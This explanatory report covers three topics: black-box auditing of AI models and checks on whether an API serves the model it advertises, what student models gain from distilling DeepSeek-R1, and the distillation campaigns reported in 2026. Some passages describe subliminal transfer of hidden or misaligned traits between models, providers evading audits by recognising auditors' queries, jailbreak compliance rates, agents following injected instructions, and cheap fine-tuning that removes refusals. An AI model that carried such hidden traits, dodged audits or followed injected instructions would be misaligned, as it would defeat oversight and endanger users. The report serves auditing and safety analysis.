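Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, criticised earlier copies of COMPAS, including a generalised additive model, for relying on ProPublica's limited set of inputs. If age is related to questionnaire answers that the auditor never sees, a copy will attribute the effect of those answers to age.

They tried to isolate the effect of age in a different way. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe (now equivant), had published a formula for its violence score, a sum of age and several other items, each multiplied by a fixed weight. As Rudin and colleagues understood the documentation, only a person's age and age at first arrest could lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier record or other risk factors, and should reflect age alone. If the formula were correct, these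 lowest scores would fall along a straight line.

The lowest scores at each age formed a curve rather than a straight line. Along it, the raw score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. This approach needs only about 100 people on the lower edge of the data, not a faithful copy of the whole score. But some of those people must have the lowest possible risk on every other item, which Rudin and colleagues could check only in part because they had none of the 12 inputs on work and education and none of the 10 on drug use.

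ProPublica had reported that COMPAS gave African Americans higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal history, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Rudin and colleagues considered ProPublica's analysis invalid because it assumed that age had a straight-line effect. They subtracted their age curve from the scores and predicted the remainder with and without race as an input. Their best model's error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that, given age and criminal history, COMPAS depended at most weakly on race.

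An equally accurate model without race shows that the scores can be explained without it, but not that COMPAS ignores race or close substitutes for it. Nor does an accurate model with race show that COMPAS uses it. Rudin and colleagues cite a study by Fisher and others that handles this better. It searches all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend on race most and least. Tan and colleagues had also asked a different question, whether scores were higher than outcomes justified, which can happen even if the scores don't use race.

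Northpointe replied that its published formula was an informal description for practitioners. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this as a sign that they had been right about age, and pointed out that the description was an equation. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges when they found surprisingly little connection between scores and criminal history. When the researchers switched to arrests, the pattern was somewhat clearer.

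Even the number of inputs was disputed. Rudin and colleagues had described COMPAS as based on 137 variables. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another study, stated that the risk assessment used six and that most of the 137 measured defendants' needs. According to the rejoinder, the violence score used up to 26. Northpointe added that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its logic, but the defendants did not. By 2020, according to the rejoinder, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. Rudin (2018) concludes more broadly that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, rather than secret ones that somebody must later explain.

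### What carries over to language models

Auditors can't apply this method directly to a language model, which has no short list of inputs like age and income. Most prompts also have no recorded outcome to compare the answer with. A copy good enough to imitate a chatbot is also a large neural network, so the auditor can examine its weights but doesn't get readable curves.

The problem of missing inputs does carry over to language models. A provider can add a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's message), and an outsider who trains a copy on the visible messages will attribute the effect of those instructions to the model. Bills can show that text was added. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked a one-line question through the gateway OpenRouter and was charged for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same for every message, which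 indicates a fixed block of added text, though Parikh could not see its contents or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. This check can miss added information, because some OpenAI models could give the current date even though Parikh was not billed for any extra tokens.

A language model trained to copy another can also pick up traits that don't visibly appear in its training data, depending on which model the training starts from. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student, another GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

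Harmful traits spread in the same way. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers on other subjects, and the team used such a model as a teacher. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

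The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different starting models. For instance, training Qwen2.5-7B on number lists generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not transfer the trait. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which began training from the same weights, did pass traits to each other.

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by d = (1, 2). On some unrelated prompt, let the output rise by 1 when either weight rises by 1, so the gradient is g = (1, 1). The teacher's output is then higher than the student's by g · d = 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Training the student to close this gap moves its weights in the direction 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3). The dot product of this direction and d is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9, or (g · d)². A square can't be negative, so a small training step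 on any prompt either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small steps. The result does not hold if the student starts with different weights, because the gap between the outputs no longer depends only on d.

An outsider copying a closed model almost always has to start from a different base model, because the original's starting weights are also secret. The copy can still gain much of the original's ability and learn any habit that appears in the collected answers, but hidden traits like the preference for owls would probably not transfer. A copy that shows no hidden bias is therefore weak evidence that the original has none.

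The copy may also have faults inherited from its own base model. An auditor can look for these by training the same base model on another model's answers and discounting whatever both copies share. To find traits of the original that the copy didn't pick up, the auditor has to query the original further.

### Checking a model by queries alone

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a company serves the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared commercial versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. In their main test, they had both versions continue 25 passages from Wikipedia about ten times each. They then counted the positions at which two replies to the same prompt had the same character, and calculated:

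difference = average match within the reference replies + average match within the API's replies − 2 × average match between the two groups

If replies match at 30 positions within each group but at only 22 between the groups, the difference is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. Two identical models would give a difference close to zero. The auditor can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the groups and recalculate the difference to find out how large it could be by chance.

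In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as another company's model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, which may be a swapped model, compression to save memory or just a system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) ran the same test on nine endpoints, and the test rejected all five that showed signs of a hidden prompt. *AgentProv*'s own test, based on which tools a model chooses, accepted four of those five.

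A test that tolerates more honest differences between providers can fail to catch cheating. When *API-TAIL* set its thresholds to allow for providers' ordinary settings, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a provider that replaced 10% of its replies, at least with short replies and 200 requests. *API-TAIL*'s own method did better overall, but with longer replies at default settings it almost never detected the substitution when the replacement was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

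Parikh's method identifies the model instead of only testing for a difference. It compares a model's one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell" with records of how often each of 94 models gives each answer. Unusual answers count the most, because a model that answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender" tends to give that answer again. With forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time.

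Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter for $7.20, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. It gave its name as Gemma 4 when asked, and its token counts matched that model's. Another mismatch looked like the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. A separate test for differences flagged 22 endpoints, but 18 of them were still recognisably the advertised model. This suggests many failures in such tests come from settings rather than fraud.

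Unofficial access looks much worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", which resell closed models in places such as China where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the three resellers they studied closely. Measured harmfulness ranged from below the official figure to nearly twice as high, so safety researchers who used a reseller may have tested a different model from the one they named.

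A provider can try to pass an audit by recognising the auditor's questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how a company could send familiar benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Classifiers trained in the study to distinguish the text of four models from that of their compressed versions did no better than guessing.

A closed model on its developer's own API has no independent reference, so outsiders can mostly only compare it with its own earlier behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this from text alone by finding prompts whose answers shift sharply after a tiny change to the model. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the team demonstrated it on 131 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues illustrate the practical value of such monitoring with three incidents in 2025 in which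 the social network X ran its Grok chatbot with altered system prompts. xAI blamed the changes on rogue employees or a bad update.

### Can queries support a rigorous audit?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outsiders can't audit a model rigorously through queries alone. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, while an outsider has to search by trial and error. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune it to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Queries reveal only the combined behaviour of a model and the filters around it, so an auditor may not be able to tell whether the model is safe or a filter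 is hiding its faults.

The statistics of testing support part of their case. If an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. A service that answers a million similar prompts a day could fail 3,000 times a day. The estimate also doesn't cover unusual prompts that the auditor didn't sample, which an attacker would look for.

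*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system in use, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than handing over the weights. They also show what users receive, but only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. The paper also considers which audits need more than query access.

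An auditor can disprove a company's claim that its model never does something with a single reproducible answer. A few hundred answers can be enough to show that a model is mislabeled, as in the Llama 4 Maverick case. But neither querying a model nor training a surrogate can establish that the model has no hidden flaw. An auditor needs the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to establish that. Without either, most outsiders can study only the model's answers.

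## DeepSeek-R1 and its students: what training on outputs passes on

The answers an auditor studies can also be used to train a rival product. What a student model learns from another model's answers has changed a lot since 2023. Much of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released a strong reasoning model and six smaller models it had trained on the larger one's outputs.

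### Early imitators learned the style

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca. They had fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on an OpenAI model's answers to a list of instructions, for less than $600 in total. Alpaca followed instructions much like a commercial chatbot. Similar projects soon appeared, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

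In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitators. They started from models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated around 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

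On standard tests of exam questions, factual questions and short programming tasks, however, the imitators did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help. The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, for example, both ChatGPT and an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's account was wrong throughout.

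Imitating a single skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in one of the factual tests, and a student trained on them came close to ChatGPT's score on that test. They concluded that matching ChatGPT across its full range of skills would take either an enormous amount of data or a stronger starting model.

Developers now have both more data and better base models. OpenThoughts 3 contains 10 billion tokens, more than 60 times as many as the largest set used in the 2023 study, and open-weight base models have improved greatly since LLaMA. The data now also includes reasoning traces, which show the steps that lead to a good answer, including mistakes the model noticed and corrected, whereas conversations posted online mostly show what a good answer looks like. Later results have therefore overturned the study's pessimistic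 conclusion, although they fit its diagnosis quite well.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek made its teacher model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. This stage used no worked examples and produced the first version, R1-Zero.

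For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received a reward. The training method compares every answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

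Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew much longer as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

R1 itself went through more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again. It then had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones and used them for another round of fine-tuning. The set used in that round contained about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless replies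 as well as correct ones.

### What the students gained

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train its students, six open-weight models from the Qwen family (made by Alibaba) and Meta's Llama family. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems with worked solutions, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. The students received only fine-tuning on these texts, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Their scores, as percentages, were:

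| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
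| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student scored within about seven points of the teacher on AIME, with less than a twentieth as many weights. Guo and colleagues report that the students also beat the instruction-tuned versions of the models they started from. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so part of their score is due to that earlier work.

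The smallest student's scores show that procedures pass on more easily than knowledge. The model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower on the science questions, where guessing alone would give 25%. Solving a competition problem depends mainly on a procedure, which the traces demonstrate. Answering a graduate-level chemistry question also depends on knowing a lot of chemistry, and a small model has little room to store it. This resembles the earlier finding that imitators gained least in factual knowledge.

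DeepSeek then checked whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It ran reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model and compared the result with the distilled student from the same base:

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
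| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled student scored higher on every test. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek had already paid. That omission matters when asking how to produce reasoning ability in the first place, but it fits a copier's situation fairly well, because someone else has paid to train the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to make small models capable, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

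Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite ranking. When they trained models both ways on the same mathematics questions, reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. A likely reason is that their teacher was usually a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which had far less to pass on than R1. The best results came from distilling first and then running reinforcement learning.

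Distillation widened the range of problems students could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning made them more reliable on a single attempt. If distillation raises a student's chance of solving a problem from zero to 2%, its accuracy barely changes, but a group of 16 answers now has a 28% chance of containing a correct one for reinforcement learning to reward. A student can therefore gain more from a teacher's outputs than its scores right after distillation suggest.

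DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allows anyone to train other models on its outputs. Such training is the lawful counterpart of the campaigns that American companies complain about.

### Full traces against summaries

R1 shows its reasoning in full, unlike most closed models. Anthropic found that a student model performs worse when it is trained only on summaries of the reasoning. A model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code changes pass the project's tests.

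The gap of 8.6 percentage points amounts to 43 problems out of 500. If the two results were independent, its standard error would be about 2.7 points, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain the gap. Random variation between training runs might explain some of it, but only repeated runs could show how much.

What the gap says about copying depends on the student's score before training, which 许's article does not give. Three invented starting scores show why:

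| Score before training | Gain from summaries | Gain from full traces | Share of the gain lost by summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.8 points | 40.4 points | 21% |
| 60% | 11.8 points | 20.4 points | 42% |
| 70% | 1.8 points | 10.4 points | 83% |

In the first case, a copier would get most of the benefit from summaries, so hiding the full traces would be a modest obstacle. In the last case, the summaries would be nearly worthless. The published scores are compatible with both cases, and they don't show that distillation made the student good at programming, because a strong base model could have accounted for most of the 71.8%.

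The article also leaves out how much data was used and which base model was trained. If the training set was small, a copier might make up for poor traces by collecting more of them, but if it was very large, the gap would look more like a lasting limit of summaries. The base model matters because Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits pass far more readily between models with the same starting weights. If Anthropic used one of its own models as the student, it might have learned more from Claude's traces than an outsider's model would.

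Other experiments have had results similar to Anthropic's. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a way to reword traces so that they keep their information but a student model learns less from them. A student with 32 billion weights scored 54.17% on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.8% after training on the reworded ones. That is a relative loss of 13.5%, but only about two of the test's 30 questions on average.

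OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses the company's own comparison to argue that hiding exact traces matters for cybersecurity. O'Shei (2026) describes the comparison in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a blog post about the OpenAI piece. OpenAI trained students on programming and defensive security tasks, and those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

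Javaheri and colleagues found that the advantage of full traces over summarised ones almost disappeared after students went through reinforcement learning. Their students had at most 3 billion weights and learned only mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Both results could be right, because a small amount of reinforcement learning may not close the gap, and security work gives a model fewer chances to practise against a reliable checker. For a developer with plenty of computing power, though, scores taken straight after distillation probably overstate how much protection summaries provide.

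### Whether the safeguards survive

Anthropic's warning about lost safeguards changed during 2026. In February, Anthropic said that distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, which is a claim about what training on outputs passes on. By October, it was saying that companies had released such models without proportionate safeguards. That claim is about what developers choose to do before release, and it could be true even if distillation had no effect on safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns more cautiously in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that copiers may not replicate a model's safety measures.

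A student can fail to learn refusals that never appear in its training data. A copier who wants programming skill sends programming questions, which are unlikely to trigger refusals. If refusals do appear, the copier may delete them as useless. Something similar happened with DeepSeek's own students. R1's last stage of training used a reward model built from 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. The students learned from samples generated before that stage and received no similar safety training afterwards.

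A student model can learn caution from its teacher's outputs, so the loss is not automatic. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the base models did, even though their factual knowledge had not improved. The imitation models had copied ChatGPT's style, including how it declines or softens replies. By the same logic, anyone who copies a model by collecting a wide range of ordinary conversations would pick up some of its safeguards without trying to.

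Fine-tuning can also weaken a student's existing safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, took a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on Alpaca's harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that R1's students were also less safe than the safety-trained models they came from. In these cases the extra training caused the decline, not the use of a closed model's outputs, so a developer who used only its own data could have the same problem.

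A developer can repair much of this damage before release, and some do far more than others. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task.

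Those are large differences, but CAISI did not test what caused them. It compared finished products from different companies, and the gap would look the same whether distillation had removed the safeguards or DeepSeek had put less work into them. CAISI is also part of a government competing with China in AI, although its figures are specific enough for others to check.

An independent test suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) describes automated jailbreak attempts using 50 harmful requests. R1 complied with all of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%, and OpenAI's newer o1-preview with only 26%. The gap between the two OpenAI models was 60 points, compared with 14 between R1 and GPT-4o. With 50 requests, small differences between models mean little, but a 60-point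 gap is far too large to be chance.

DeepSeek's own assessment is similar. Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and say that adding a separate risk control system makes the model safer. That system protects people who use DeepSeek's service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without it.

People who download a model can also remove its refusals deliberately. The R1 paper acknowledges that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's protections. This takes little effort. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The risk applies to every open-weight model, including those whose developers never used anyone else's outputs. Deliberate removal doesn't explain CAISI's or Cisco's results, however, because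 both tested R1 models as DeepSeek released them, not versions altered by users.

The available evidence therefore supports Anthropic's October wording better than its February wording. Some Chinese open-weight models have had weak safeguards, and a student trained on a narrow set of answers often lacks them. To measure how much of the weakness comes from unauthorised distillation, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the closed model's outputs, then test both versions before and after the developer's usual safety training.

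### How much distillation adds near the frontier

R1's students show that a small model can gain a great deal from a much stronger teacher. The American complaints concern developers whose models are already close to the best, and for them the benefit is harder to measure. Anthropic says that distillation lets competitors approach the frontier in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and that overseas laboratories have used it extensively to keep pace. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also treats distillation as a serious route to catching up, alongside industrial espionage and efforts to obtain more chips. CNAS (2026) adds that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send.

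Whether R1 itself learned from another company's models is disputed. Interconnects recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues respond that DeepSeek-V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of its pretraining. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly.

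That reply is about pretraining, while a developer would normally use stolen reasoning traces later, in fine-tuning. R1-Zero is better evidence because it skipped fine-tuning and still reached 77.9% on AIME. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, most of that mathematical ability came from reinforcement learning. But the company also says that the many worked solutions in the pretraining data helped the base model produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could then select. An unknown share of those solutions came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could benefit from them without querying OpenAI, and no API restriction could have removed them from the web.

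The scores from R1's intermediate stages give a rough idea of what fine-tuning adds to a model that is already strong:

| Test | Before the large fine-tuning stage | After it | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference for its replies) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

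Scores in mathematics and competition programming barely moved, because reinforcement learning had already improved them. The score for editing code, a skill that DeepSeek had not trained much before, rose by 19 points. At an earlier stage, after fine-tuning on the few thousand readable examples, the model scored only 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Most of the reasoning samples in the large stage came from DeepSeek's own model, so the table can't show what a better teacher would have added. It suggests that good examples help a strong developer most with skills it hasn't yet trained much.

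Lambert takes a similar view in Interconnects. He argues that Claude is now most valuable for teaching other models agentic behaviour, meaning long tasks in which a model uses tools and acts on the results, and he expects this value to fade. Such tasks are expensive to turn into reinforcement learning problems because the developer has to build an environment and a way to check success. Until it has built its own, recordings of a capable model doing the work are a useful shortcut. They might save a competitor months without being the main source of its model's ability.

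Lambert also objects to treating distillation as something that only Chinese companies do. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia trained its recent Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. The Olmo models, which Lambert helped to build at the Allen Institute for AI, were trained on outputs from both open and closed models. When asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk first replied that AI companies generally distil. As a developer of open models, Lambert also has an interest in how distillation is viewed. Even if the practice is widespread, it can still give a large advantage to the companies that use it most.

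The number of exchanges a company collects is a poor guide to what it gained from them. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's February report collected 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples used to train R1's students. The largest collected 13 million. If each were as long as an OpenThoughts example, they would total about 100 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Yet training on only 800,000 samples changed R1's students dramatically, so even a small collection can matter if it is well chosen and the student has much room to improve.

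Copiers' need for computing power also matters for export policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that favours government action, cites Anthropic's observation that distillation at scale takes substantial compute. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* concludes that restricting chip exports would also limit distillation. If so, distillation lets a competitor do more with its chips but does not replace them. It would most help a developer that is short of chips but already skilled enough to follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which is roughly the position of the leading Chinese laboratories.

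## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Between February and September 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three US government agencies publicly reported distillation campaigns against American models. All except Google blamed developers in China. Over those months, the largest published total rose from 16 million exchanges to about 190 million. Outsiders can check very little of this, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' logs.

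### Three disclosures in February

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and said it had detected new ways of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. According to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper The News, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests, and employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

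In the memo, OpenAI also mentioned Chinese universities. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI said that university laboratories and Chinese model developers were using its models in ways that would be highly beneficial for creating competing models. That describes what the outputs could be useful for, and it would also fit a lot of ordinary research.

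Google published its own findings the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's language model, which normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts instructed Gemini to think in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems caught the attack as it happened.

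In its report, Google attributed extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any country as their source. In written testimony for a House hearing in April, Mahmood nevertheless cited the report when stating that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. The report does blame groups in China for other misuse of Gemini, such as research for hacking.

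Anthropic's post of 23 February was the first to give figures for each company. It reported over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Accounts with synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata traced to particular researchers |
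| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as the time it was sent and the account that sent it. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

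DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, although it was the main target of OpenAI's memo. Some of its prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Others asked how to answer questions about dissidents or party leaders in ways a censor would allow. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid those subjects. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

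Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories got it from proxy services. These services resell access by sending customers' requests through large numbers of accounts and replacing any that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

### Alibaba and Moonshot in the summer

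Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. The company said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report on Euronext's website. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

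Anthropic's public account doesn't quite match this. Its September report describes the campaigns it attributed to Chinese laboratories as aimed at its Opus models, a different line from Fable, and does not mention Fable in its account of Moonshot. It describes only one laboratory, Zhipu, as trying to distil Fable, and Zhipu gave up. The government may have had other information, from Anthropic or elsewhere, but it has not published any.

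### The agencies' advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They also say that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development.

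The part about DeepSeek has a problem with its dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the 12 models came out after that:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
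| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

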